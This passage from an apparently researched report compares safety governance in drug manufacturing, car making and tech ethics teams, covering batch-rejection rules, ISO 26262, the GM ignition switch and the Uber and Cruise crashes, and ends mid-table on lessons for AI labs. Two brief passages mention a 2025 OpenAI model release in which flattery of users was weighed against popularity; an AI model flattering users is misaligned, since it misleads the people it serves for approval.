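Interviewees most often coped by no longer talking about ethics. A woman whom Ali and colleagues call Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" with engineers and told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Others argued that fixing a fault costs less before launch than after, or asked in meetings what would happen if the investigative news organisation ProPublica found out. An ethics owner told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics "never makes you money" but "can save you a lot of money".

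The tactic works well for some harms. If a speech recogniser misunderstands people with a certain accent, for example, the company can count the errors, an engineer can fix them without giving anything up, and the affected users would like the product more. Product teams often feared that such fixes would make their models less accurate, but one interviewee in trust and safety told Ali and colleagues that he had not found this in practice.

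Making a business case for safety works badly when the harm comes from what the company is measuring. An intern at a company that depended on engagement had to show that leaving a feature alone would lose more money than slowing it down. He said he never saw concrete enough evidence. His team would have had to connect the platform with events in people's lives, using data the company wasn't well equipped to provide. Until someone managed this, the feature stayed as it was.

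Some harms fall on people who don't use the product, such as the neighbours of someone radicalised online, and improving the customer's experience doesn't help them. Other harms have no agreed threshold. When ethics staff recommended tools for comparing a model's performance across groups, engineers asked whether the target was 80% or 85%, and nobody could tell them. Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had seen a case where the best solution was to leave AI out of a feature, which is hard to present as a product improvement.

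Participants in a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Several groups said a company should ask whether to build a system at all before trying to make it fair. They wanted people at many levels to have a veto that other considerations couldn't override. The participants were self-selected and worked from the example of an invented company, so their proposal is considered but untested.

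Recasting concerns as product-quality problems may also change what staff look for. A researcher who has won arguments by talking about product quality will probably choose to raise other concerns that fit. Metcalf and colleagues worried about this when they described ethics owners limiting themselves to what the market would allow. They also noticed that companies seldom talk about products they decided not to launch, so newcomers learn from public disasters and hear almost nothing about quiet successes.

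### Recent studies

Conditions have improved since those interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. In the early studies, staff often tested for bias only after a public embarrassment or because one person cared. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, routine tests and review boards. At some companies, good documentation of how a model performs now counts towards the performance targets of the people who write it, which seems a better way to judge them than by clicks.

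Even so, more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. That doesn't mean three-quarters of companies neglect it, because the studies aren't a sample of companies and researchers tend to study places where something is wrong. Still, the complaint persisted from 2019 to 2025, even as awareness and staffing improved. Start-ups had the most difficulty because they were short of money and in a hurry.

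Deng and colleagues also found that ethics staff do better when someone outside the team wants the work. Explainability gained support once customers asked for it. Regulation helped too, even before it took effect, because product managers who don't care about fairness may still worry about fines. Appeals to long-term profit are among the most popular arguments, but many practitioners thought they tended to produce superficial compliance, with companies choosing the ethical practices that suited the business.

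Most of this research concerns fairness, privacy and explainability in existing products, so it is closer to product alignment than to long-horizon safety research. If staff struggle to win support for addressing harms to present users, they should find it even harder to win support for addressing harms from future systems. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they contain many accounts of what makes ethics work easier but very little evidence about which arrangements make products safer.

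## Pharmaceutical quality units and the legal power to reject a batch

Some ethics staff in the workshop run by Rakova and colleagues wanted a veto that no other consideration could override. Federal rules dating from 1978 give quality staff at American drug plants something close to this. Drugs are a good test of what such a veto achieves because patients can't tell whether a tablet contains 50 milligrams of a medicine or 40, and will probably blame the illness if the weaker tablet fails to help.

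Gopesh Anand, who studies how drug plants are run, describes the resulting conflict in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*. Companies need new features to sell their products, but they also have to follow the procedures that give existing products the consistency customers take for granted. Anand says the two goals can work against each other.

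### What the law requires

The main rule is section 211.22 of the federal drug regulations, *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (eCFR). It requires every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, labels, partly finished material and finished drugs. The unit also approves or rejects any specification that affects a drug's strength or purity, so a production manager can't get a failed batch approved by relaxing the limit. The company must put the unit's duties in writing and follow them.

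Section 211.22 gives a pharmaceutical quality unit the power to reject a batch, with no exception for expensive ones. OpenAI's expert testers had no comparable power to reject GPT-4o, and Meta's advertiser-vetting team had to consider how much revenue its decisions cost.

Section 211.22 gives the quality unit the power to reject a batch but doesn't guarantee the unit's independence. It doesn't specify whom the head of quality reports to, who sets her pay or how many analysts she can hire. A company could satisfy its wording and still pay the head of quality a bonus for every batch shipped. Car safety standards, by contrast, set levels of independence that reviewers must meet.

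A second rule, section 211.192 (eCFR, *Production record review*), requires the unit to review and approve all of a batch's production records before the company releases the batch. The company must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy or failure to meet a specification, even if it has already distributed the batch, and extend the investigation to other batches that might share the fault.

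The records matter because laboratories test only a sample. If 1% of the tablets in a large batch are too weak and the laboratory tests 20, it has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of missing every weak one. *Key person ethical decision-making and substandard drugs rejection intentions*, a 2020 study of drug makers in China, describes drugs that pass their tests even though the plant broke the manufacturing rules. Inspecting the plant is a much better way to find them, but Chinese regulators made only 234 on-site inspections in 2018, in a country with about 7,000 registered manufacturers.

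Production records can reveal a fault that tests on a sample of tablets miss. Suppose a plant mixes enough powder for 100,000 tablets, expects to get at least 97,000, and counts 94,000. Every tablet in the sample may be perfect, but the company still has to find out what happened to the missing powder. Some of it could be stuck in a machine and contaminate the next product.

### The European qualified person

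In the European Union, a named individual called the qualified person must certify each batch before release, as set out in the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015). According to GMP-Verlag's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, this person must ensure that the company made and checked the batch in line with national law, the drug's marketing authorisation (its licence for sale) and good manufacturing practice (the standard rules for making medicines).

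Naming one person makes it harder for colleagues to spread the blame so widely that nobody is held responsible, but she still depends on them. She has to take personal responsibility for some duties, while *Finally published*, a summary of the revised rules, notes that she can delegate much of the other work and rely on the company's quality system. Someone who certifies several batches a day can't repeat the tests herself, so the reliability of her certification depends on the information she receives.

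### A batch that fails its test

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory tests a batch of heart tablets that should each contain 50 milligrams of the active ingredient, with an allowed range of 95% to 105% of that amount. The result is 93%, but the plant manager has promised the batch to a wholesaler by Friday.

The quality unit first checks whether the laboratory made a mistake, such as diluting the sample wrongly. If it did, the unit can set the result aside and test again. This step is easy to abuse, because a hurried laboratory can assume that it made an error and repeat the test until the batch passes. If a bad batch has a 20% chance of passing any one test, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least once in five attempts. If the analyst keeps only the passing result, the file won't show the failed tests.

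Inspectors have found signs of this sort of behaviour. FDAnews' *Problems With Quality Control Unit Top 483 Observations* describes incomplete laboratory records, data discarded in rubbish bins, backdated production records, shared passwords and disabled audit trails (automatic logs of who changed what).

If the laboratory was right, the unit investigates production. A worker may have weighed an ingredient wrongly, or a mixer may have stopped halfway through. The unit then has to find out which other batches went through the same mixer. An honest answer could implicate five batches that patients are already taking, so a manager who would have accepted losing one batch now has a reason to prefer a narrower explanation. One expert told FDAnews that companies often seemed to investigate "to exonerate the product".

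At the last step, the wider drug rules in the eCFR require the company to reject a drug that fails its specification, although it may reprocess the material if the result then meets every standard. The plant manager therefore gains little by arguing that 93% is close enough, and does better to dispute the figure itself. He can also put pressure on the quality unit without mentioning the batch, by complaining about slow testing or refusing to pay for another analyst.

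### What inspectors find

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects plants to check whether they follow these rules. Inspectors list what they find on Form 483, and the agency may send a warning letter if the problems are serious. According to FDAnews, problems with the quality unit were the most common observation on the forms. The unit is responsible for so much that an inspector can cite it for almost any fault the company should have caught, so this ranking doesn't mean that quality staff are the most common cause of problems.

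Warning letters have long cited inadequate investigations too. *Production Record Review* counted 39 letters to drug manufacturers in the 2011 fiscal year, down from 41 the year before. For the fourth time, companies had broken section 211.192 more often than any other rule, typically by not thoroughly investigating a failed batch.

*Tasks of Quality Control Unit during Validations* describes a letter in which the FDA told a company that its quality unit wasn't fulfilling its responsibility to ensure that the plant followed good manufacturing practice. The agency wanted written procedures that set out the unit's tasks and its authority to review and approve any work affecting product quality. This included validation, in which a company demonstrates that a process reliably produces what it should. The FDA can thus object to a unit's lack of authority before anyone shows that a particular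 tablet was bad.

*FDA Global Drug Inspections* (Cuddy, Lu and Ridley, 2023), which covers inspections from 2012 to 2022, has the best figures on the share of plants with serious problems. In 2019, 14% of domestic inspections and 9% of foreign ones ended with the FDA calling for official action, according to a summary by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The shares had doubled by 2021. Quality may have worsened during the pandemic, but the FDA was also making far fewer visits and probably reserved them for the plants it trusted least.

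Inspections were slow to recover after the pandemic. Cuddy and colleagues found that in 2022 the FDA made 79% fewer foreign inspections and 35% fewer domestic ones than in 2019, with no matching fall in drug production or imports. The Associated Press later counted about 2,000 plants that the agency hadn't inspected since before the pandemic (Fortune, 2024). The FDA replied that it gave priority to the riskiest sites and that only 6% of those it inspected the previous year had serious problems. If it identified the riskiest sites correctly, the rate across all plants should be lower. But nobody can be sure about a plant that no inspector has entered for five years. In *Drug Safety* (2024), Congress's audit office, the GAO, urged the agency to do more to keep its inspectors.

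None of these percentages measures how often a quality unit releases a bad batch. A plant with poor records can still make good tablets, and well-kept records can be false. Inspectors also differ in strictness.

### Whether strictness causes shortages

Critics of strict inspection argue, with some justification, that it can harm patients by interrupting the supply of drugs. In the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014), the economist Richard Manning cites government figures showing that American drug shortages rose from 154 in 2007 to 456 in 2012. Supply disruptions linked to manufacturing quality were a key cause, and they often occurred around the time of FDA inspections.

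An inspection might cause a shortage by closing a production line, or it might expose a line that was about to fail anyway. Gies Business' *Study* (2025) reports Iris Wang and Gopesh Anand's finding that plants with unfavourable inspection results went on to have fewer shortages, contrary to a 2016 government report. A plausible reason is that a bad result obliges the company to make repairs it had been putting off. The finding is an association, so it can't rule out other explanations, but it weakens the idea that regulators must choose between strict standards and a steady supply. It also resembles the case for a negative alignment tax, except that these companies had an inspector forcing them to invest.

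### Ranbaxy and Emergent

A quality unit can judge only the evidence it is given. In 2009 the FDA invoked its Application Integrity Policy, which it uses when it doubts a company's data, against a plant in Paonta Sahib, India, owned by Ranbaxy, a large maker of generic drugs. Pharma Manufacturing reported that the truthfulness of information in the company's drug applications was in question. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013 to charges that included making false statements about when it had tested how well drugs kept in storage.

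A company's guilty plea doesn't establish what each employee knew. Honest reviewers who received false test dates could have followed section 211.192 exactly and still approved the drugs. If quality staff had helped to write the false dates, their power to reject a batch gave even less protection, because they were taking part in the fraud. In either case, the legal veto did not protect against false records, and it took outside investigators to expose them.

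In 2021 Emergent BioSolutions, a contractor in Baltimore, was making COVID-19 vaccines for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, and it contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine with material from the AstraZeneca one. Johnson & Johnson's tests caught the problem before the batch reached the public. Section 211.22 makes a company's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting drugs that a contractor like Emergent makes for it.

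Johnson & Johnson's staff had an advantage over Emergent's because they could reject the batch without condemning their own plant's work. Their rejection kept that batch from patients, but it didn't give them the power to fix Emergent's process. Emergent's managers still controlled the process, and congressional investigators reported in 2022 that they had concealed evidence of quality problems from federal inspectors.

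### When it helps to be close

Research on drug plants complicates the conclusion these cases might suggest, that quality improves as the people responsible for it move further from production.

*Colocation Still Matters* (Gray, Siemsen and Vasudeva, 2015) followed US-based plants from 1994 to 2007 and compared those that shared a site with research and development with those that didn't. Those that shared a site had better conformance quality on average, meaning they were better at making products to specification. The advantage lasted throughout the period, even though email and video calls should have made distance matter less. It was larger in big firms and in plants whose processes depended on tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to write down.

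Interviews for an earlier version of the study help explain why. The researchers spoke to four senior executives who had worked under both arrangements, and all four preferred having the two groups together, according to an account published by the Carlson School, where two of the researchers worked. One executive said that staff at a shared site learned to solve problems faster, while people at a company with separate sites had been more "numbers-focused" and had lower success rates. The researchers had expected that sharing a site might blur each group's purpose, but the gains from solving problems together outweighed any such loss.

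Agreement among four executives is weak evidence by itself, and a commentator from the device maker Medtronic warned that recent experience would influence their answers. The plant data have a different weakness, because companies don't decide at random where to put researchers and may favour the plants that already work best. The study controlled for differences between industries, plants and firms, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Its measure of quality also relies on FDA inspection records, so it partly reflects how well a plant satisfies inspectors.

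Jeffrey Macher and Jackson Nickerson reached a similar conclusion after comparing 42 plants owned by 19 manufacturers, including how the plants handled deviations from procedure. BioPharm International's *Want Better Results?* summarizes the lesson in its headline as keeping decisions close to the operation. Physical distance may matter less than whether people understand each other. In another study involving Gray, experts scored inspection reports and found a slightly higher quality risk at plants in Puerto Rico. According to Pharmafile's *Offshoring pharma manufacturing increases risk, says study*, the risk was unrelated to a plant's distance from headquarters. Gray attributed the risk to the difficulty of passing on knowledge across differences in language and values.

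Familiarity seems to do more harm when someone's job is to judge the plant. Medical Xpress (2017) describes a study of medical device plants co-written by Enno Siemsen, who also co-wrote the colocation paper. The risk of a future recall was 21% higher after an FDA investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. A 10% risk after the first visit would therefore rise to about 12% after the second and 16% after the third. Siemsen suggested that plant managers get used to an inspector and relax their standards.

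The pattern held whatever score the investigator gave, so a good report from a familiar investigator was less reassuring than the same report from one new to the plant. Plants with a troubled history may attract more repeat visits, which could account for some of the increase. Familiarity is still a plausible explanation, and the FDA can easily address it by sending a different investigator next time.

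These results are fairly consistent with each other. Knowing the machine and the people who run it helps someone work out why a tablet is too weak, but someone deciding whether the plant is good enough can know those people too well. A quality unit does both jobs, investigating failed batches and then ruling on them. Neither Siemsen's study of inspectors nor the colocation study compared quality units close to production with units further away, so they can't show whether closeness helps or hurts the unit overall.

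### How standards slip between inspections

Even a well-placed unit has to keep following its procedures after the inspector has left. In *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012) used FDA inspection records from around the world to see whether plants do. They found that compliance with quality routines tended to decay over time, much faster at some plants than at others. The decay was widespread, and inspections halted it. Cuddy and colleagues later also found that compliance was lower when more time had passed since the last inspection.

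Mergers also appeared to cause decay, while acquisitions appeared to halt it. Anand told the University of Illinois News Bureau that merging companies argue over who is in charge and how to do things, while staff worry about losing their jobs. In an acquisition, the buyer is usually the healthier firm and may bring better quality controls. A reorganisation can therefore raise or lower standards, depending partly on which firm's practices are kept.

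The study can't fully separate the effect of time from how the FDA chooses which plants to inspect. If the agency leaves a plant alone for years and returns only after hearing of trouble, long gaps between inspections will be associated with bad results even if nothing decayed gradually. Manning, the economist, complained that the study identified some of the causes of decay but wasn't equipped to explain how to prevent it. The study also had too little information to compare plants outside the United States and Europe, although manufacturing was growing fastest in Asia.

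Siemsen nevertheless drew practical advice from it. He told the Medical Industry Leadership Institute that the FDA should prioritize plants it hasn't visited for a long time and inspect any plant that goes through a merger. Companies should arrange their own regular checks, such as mock inspections that involve senior managers, even when everything looks fine.

### What the veto leaves to managers

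When quality staff have the legal power to reject a batch, a production manager who wants to ship a bad one cannot simply overrule them. He has to persuade them that the batch is good, mislead them, frighten them or break the law, and most of these leave evidence that an inspector could find. The power is especially useful against ordinary deadline pressure, because a delivery date rarely tempts people to commit a crime.

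But a company's managers still decide how pleasant it is to work in quality. An editorial in Pharma Manufacturing on the decay study mentions a maker of non-prescription drugs whose managers scolded quality staff for bringing bad news and tried to keep the lines running no matter what. Section 211.22 gave those employees the authority to reject a batch, but it couldn't make them eager to find a reason to do so.

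Anand and colleagues noticed that senior managers at the plants with the best compliance records took an active interest in quality and ran internal checks. These managers also made following the routines a performance target in its own right, and did not let people compromise on it when costs rose or a delivery was late.

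## Automotive safety engineering: standards, accident investigations and recall studies

American law doesn't give a car maker's safety engineers a veto like the one it gives a drug company's quality unit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum standards for new cars and can act when it learns of a defect. Within those limits, the company decides which faults are dangerous and who checks that decision. Many car makers and suppliers use an international standard, ISO 26262, to help make these decisions for electrical and electronic systems.

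### Grading a hazard and choosing a reviewer

Engineers using the standard imagine a system failing in a particular driving situation, such as the brakes failing on a motorway, and give the hazard three scores:

- Severity, S, runs from 0 for no injuries to 3 for injuries that may well kill.
- Exposure, E, runs from 0 to 4 and measures how often cars are in that driving situation, whether or not the part fails.
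- Controllability, C, runs from 0 to 3 and is higher when people on the road would find it harder to avoid the harm.

The scores determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). Engineers use this level to set safety requirements that leave an acceptable risk, as Omnex (2019) explains in a training course. The standard sets out the levels in a table, but adding the scores gives the same answer if none of them is 0:

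S + E + C = 7 for ASIL A, 8 for B, 9 for C and 10 for D

If the total is below 7 or any score is 0, the hazard gets no ASIL and the company can rely on its ordinary quality procedures. Brake failure on a motorway might score 3 + 4 + 3, which makes it ASIL D.

Someone then has to review the engineers' work. The higher the ASIL, the more independent the reviewer must be, according to 42HOW, a car technology site. The standard has four levels of independence.

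| Level | Who may review the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The standard recommends a review but doesn't require one. Anyone except the author may do it. | A colleague at the next desk |
| I1 | The company must have the work reviewed by someone other than the author. | The same colleague |
| I2 | The reviewer must be outside the author's team and have a different direct boss. | An engineer from another team in the department |
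| I3 | The reviewer must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority over the release. | An engineer from a separate safety department, or an outside firm |

For the final safety assessment, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 specifies no independence level for ASIL A, I0 for B, I2 for C and I3 for D. A colleague on the same team can therefore assess a system graded B, but a brake system graded D must be assessed by someone outside the brake department. The grading itself needs an I3 review whatever the result. Otherwise, a team that graded a hazard too low would also avoid review by the person most likely to notice the mistake.

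Like the drug rules, the standard leaves the reviewer's pay to the company, so even an I3 reviewer could get a bonus for on-time launches. An annex lists signs of a poor safety culture, including rewards that favour cost and schedule over safety, but the annex is only guidance.

The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German electronics industry association, describes full compliance with the standard as the usual minimum and generally not enough to make a product safe. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard covers hazards from malfunctions but not nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when it works as designed.

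### The General Motors ignition switch

Several years before the first edition of ISO 26262 came out in 2011, General Motors (GM) rated an ignition defect as less serious than it was, and many people died as a result. In the Chevrolet Cobalt, a small car that GM began making in 2004, a heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn the ignition from "run" to "accessory". The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags wouldn't inflate in a crash.

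In March 2014 GM asked Anton Valukas, a lawyer, to find out why it had taken so long to recall the car. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told a Senate committee that a single engineer had approved a switch that fell far below GM's specification.

GM's engineers knew from the start that the cars could stall, but they didn't consider this a safety issue. Joseph Taylor, the programme's quality manager, had a test car stall while he was driving it, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. He and others still thought of stalling as an inconvenience. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* quotes Valukas as saying that GM saw the problem as "something annoying but not particularly problematic".

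If GM had called stalling a safety defect, it would have had to tell the regulator and recall the cars. Because the engineers called it a convenience problem, any repair had to justify its cost, and several committees debated whether any did. In 2005 GM decided that a better switch was "not an acceptable business case", presumably counting warranty claims and annoyed customers but not deaths. It later made the same changes for less than a dollar per switch plus $400,000 for new tooling, according to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014).

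Under ISO 26262, the same ignition switch can get very different scores depending on how engineers judge the effects of a stall. If they think the stall merely annoys people, its severity is 0 and it gets no ASIL. If they know that the airbags will fail too, the severity could be 3. With an exposure of 4 and a controllability of 2, the total would then be 9, or ASIL C. These scores are illustrative. The engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the airbags.

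OpenAI's launch tests in April 2025 had a similar weakness. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so OpenAI weighed flattery against everything else that affected how much people liked the model.

The dates below come from Valukas's testimony, internal General Motors documents (2014), and the opening statements in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016).

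| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2004 | GM opens a report on keys that turn too easily, then closes it without action because the part "met requirements". |
| June 2005 | GM opens an investigation into stalling and closes it five days later, with a plan to advise dealers and alter the key. |
| April 2006 | The engineer who approved the original switch approves a stronger one but keeps the old part number. |
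| 2007 | GM staff start to recognise that Cobalt airbags are failing in crashes. |
| 2009 | GM connects the failures with the car's power mode, but not with the switch. |
| 2011 | GM's outside lawyers warn that it may have to pay punitive damages for the delay. |
| 2013 | An expert working for a dead driver's family takes two switches apart and finds that they differ. |
| February 2014 | GM begins the recall, about ten months after learning of the difference. |

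For years, GM's investigators couldn't understand why cars from the 2008 model year onwards had such different accident records from earlier ones. The switch's part number was the same, and the engineer told them he had never changed the switch.

GM also overlooked evidence in its own files. In 2007 Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, found that the ignition of a crashed Cobalt had slipped into "accessory" and disabled the airbags. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) recounts that GM had an electronic copy of his report that year, but that no engineer investigating the switch reported seeing it until 2014. By then GM had also estimated the cost of repairs in an internal presentation, at $14.2 million for key inserts and $37.7 million for new switches.

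### Whether GM traded safety for money

In a General Motors release, chief executive Mary Barra said Valukas had found no evidence that any employee traded safety for cost. This fits Valukas's view that the engineers focused on cost because they didn't understand the danger. An engineer who thinks he is weighing money against convenience won't feel that he is risking lives. But Valukas also wrote that he couldn't rule out an effect from the "atmosphere of cost-cutting" (quoted in *'The GM nod,' 'The GM salute' and a clash of cultures*, 2014). People under pressure to save money have a reason not to ask whether a fault is dangerous if calling it dangerous makes it expensive.

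The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thought Valukas had been too lenient with GM. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* points out that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls, and that GM had lost a court case over whether a loss of power on the road was a safety defect. In a letter to Valukas, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) accused him of leaving out documents that showed GM's top managers treating stalling as a safety matter. So some people at GM almost certainly knew that stalling was a safety problem, which makes it harder to excuse the Cobalt's engineers if they did not.

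Valukas wasn't fully independent either. GM commissioned his report, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2015) addressed its settlement with the company to him, among other lawyers. His account is still damaging to GM, which makes it more believable, but it is probably more reliable on what engineers did than on how much senior managers knew.

The ABI's *GMs Board Is Seen as Slow in Reacting to Safety Crisis* summarises a *New York Times* investigation that found GM's directors rarely discussed safety outside periodic reviews of product quality. The ignition switch fault, which engineers had classed as an annoyance, was unlikely to stand out in those reviews. The regulator, NHTSA, also missed the fault, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) describes several failures by the agency to analyse and act on information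 it already had.

By September 2015, GM had acknowledged 15 deaths, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The compensation fund that GM set up under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015). The fund's count is presumably higher because a fund can compensate families without requiring them to prove in court that the ignition switch caused the crash.

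GM paid $900 million to settle the criminal case and admitted that it had failed to disclose a safety defect. The settlement also assigned an independent monitor to review GM's recall process, its public statements about safety and how it shared engineering data. Fifteen employees left the company, and GM disciplined five more. GM appointed a vice president for vehicle safety, started a programme for staff to report safety concerns, and created a separate risk committee on its board (DBusiness, *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*, 2019). The reporting programme and the monitor seem the most relevant to the original mistake because they gave people outside the Cobalt team more chances to question how it had classified a fault.

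### Uber's test car

A self-driving car can kill someone while all its parts work as designed. ISO 26262 does not cover this kind of hazard, but a newer companion standard, ISO 21448, does. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's driving system recorded no faults during the trip.

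The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
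|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | It detected her for the first time and placed her outside the car's path. |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | It treated her as stationary. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | It predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | It treated her as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | It found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her. |
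| 1.2 | Bicycle | It predicted a collision and suppressed braking for one second. |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't tell that she was walking across the road. It also couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers.

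Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the human operator could take over, but the car did not warn her that the delay had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether, not if it would just make the collision less severe.

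Stopping from speed v within distance d requires a deceleration of v² / 2d. When the software detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from the woman, so it needed about 0.85 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This ignores the time the brakes needed to reach full force. Police found that the car could manage 0.92 g on that road, but Uber had limited automatic braking to 0.71 g. Even with full braking, the margin would have been extremely small. The software had classed the collision as unavoidable under Uber's limits, so it did very little to reduce the impact.

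Uber had sensible reasons to want smooth braking, since passengers dislike sudden stops and a needless one can cause a crash. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable. Its main criticism was that Uber had also removed other protections. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. In autumn 2017, Uber also cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more test cars.

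The remaining operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and said Uber's poor safety culture led to several contributing causes. People are very bad at monitoring an automated system that rarely fails, and they get worse at it as the system becomes more reliable.

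Uber had given the operator a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. A supervisor could judge all of these without knowing whether she watched the road. A camera in the car could have shown this, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. When Uber did review recordings between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy.

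The group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, and nobody whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also the safety manager. The person responsible for getting the tests done was therefore also responsible for deciding whether they were too dangerous.

Uber stopped testing after the crash and resumed nine months later with two operators in each car, real-time monitoring of their attention, and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It removed the one-second delay and changed the software to account for jaywalkers. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The speed of these improvements suggests that Uber could have made at least some of them earlier if it had been someone's job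 to insist on them. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now testing at 25 mph instead of 45.

Uber moved operational safety and training out of the operations department and into a new safety department, independent of the development and testing teams. Any employee could now ask for a halt to testing on safety grounds. The company expected to take until 2024 to finish a full safety management system, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving group to Aurora, a competitor. There was therefore little time to see whether the new arrangements would work under commercial pressure.

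### Cruise and what it told regulators

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which GM controlled. The taxi hit her too. Cruise said in a statement that the taxi mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators after the accident. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials the next day. The staff who gave the briefings did not mention it. They planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but connection problems probably disrupted the video in three meetings. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that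 their car had caused the accident.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel's report criticised the company's managers for poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators (Fortune, 2024). Unlike GM's engineers, who had failed to recognise a danger for years, Cruise's staff recognised what had happened within hours, but concern for the company's reputation shaped what they told people outside. Quinn Emanuel did not examine how safe the cars were. It interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors but no regulators, so its conclusion that Cruise meant to disclose the dragging rests mainly on employees' memories and company documents.

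### Comparing companies that failed with those that didn't

Investigators study accidents and seldom visit companies where a similar structure worked. Suppose 40 companies have no safety manager and 60 have one, and fatal accidents happen at four of the first group and six of the second. Someone who investigated only the accidents would find four companies without a safety manager and might well blame the lack of one, although the accident rate is 10% in both groups. The NTSB's case against Uber is stronger because it traces how particular decisions removed particular protections, but it doesn't show how many other companies tested cars in the same way without killing anyone.

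Statistical studies of product recalls can include companies that had no recalls. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that companies with more debt were more likely to recall products, plausibly because a company short of cash cuts spending on quality, which saves money immediately while the faults appear later. But debt may not be the cause, since a badly run company might both borrow too much and make poor products.

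Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) found more recalls at companies that gave their chief executives more of their pay in stock options. An option lets an executive buy a share at a fixed price, so she gains if the share price rises above it but needn't buy if the price falls. Suppose the fixed price and the current price are both $50, and cutting a safety programme makes the share price equally likely to become $70 or $20. Shareholders lose $5 a share on average, but the executive gains $10 per option on average, because each option is worth either $20 or nothing. The study concerns the people who decide how much money and time safety staff get, not how those staff are paid, and it isn't confined to car makers.

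Recalls are an awkward measure of safety because a company can recall cars only after it or a regulator finds a fault. Suppose two car makers each sell cars with ten dangerous faults. The careful one finds eight and the careless one finds three, so the careful one has more recalls and safer cars. A simple count also gives a misprinted label the same weight as a faulty airbag.

GM's record shows how recall counts can mislead as a measure of safety. GM announced 39 recalls between January and mid-June 2014, according to the chairman of the House subcommittee investigating it. Judged by recalls, it was doing far worse that year than in 2005, when it closed its investigation of the Cobalt in five days. Recall counts could also understate the effect of debt on safety, because indebted companies may put off recalls they can't afford.

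## Which lessons carry over to AI labs, and which protections have been tried

A drug company's quality unit works under unusually good conditions. It has an agreed specification, a test it can run before release and the legal power to reject a batch. It also knows that inspectors may read its files and patients may sue. The table shows how far car makers, online platforms and AI labs share these conditions in the United States. In the table, a "legal power to stop" is one that the law gives to a company's own staff.

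| Condition | Drug makers | Car makers | Platforms | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
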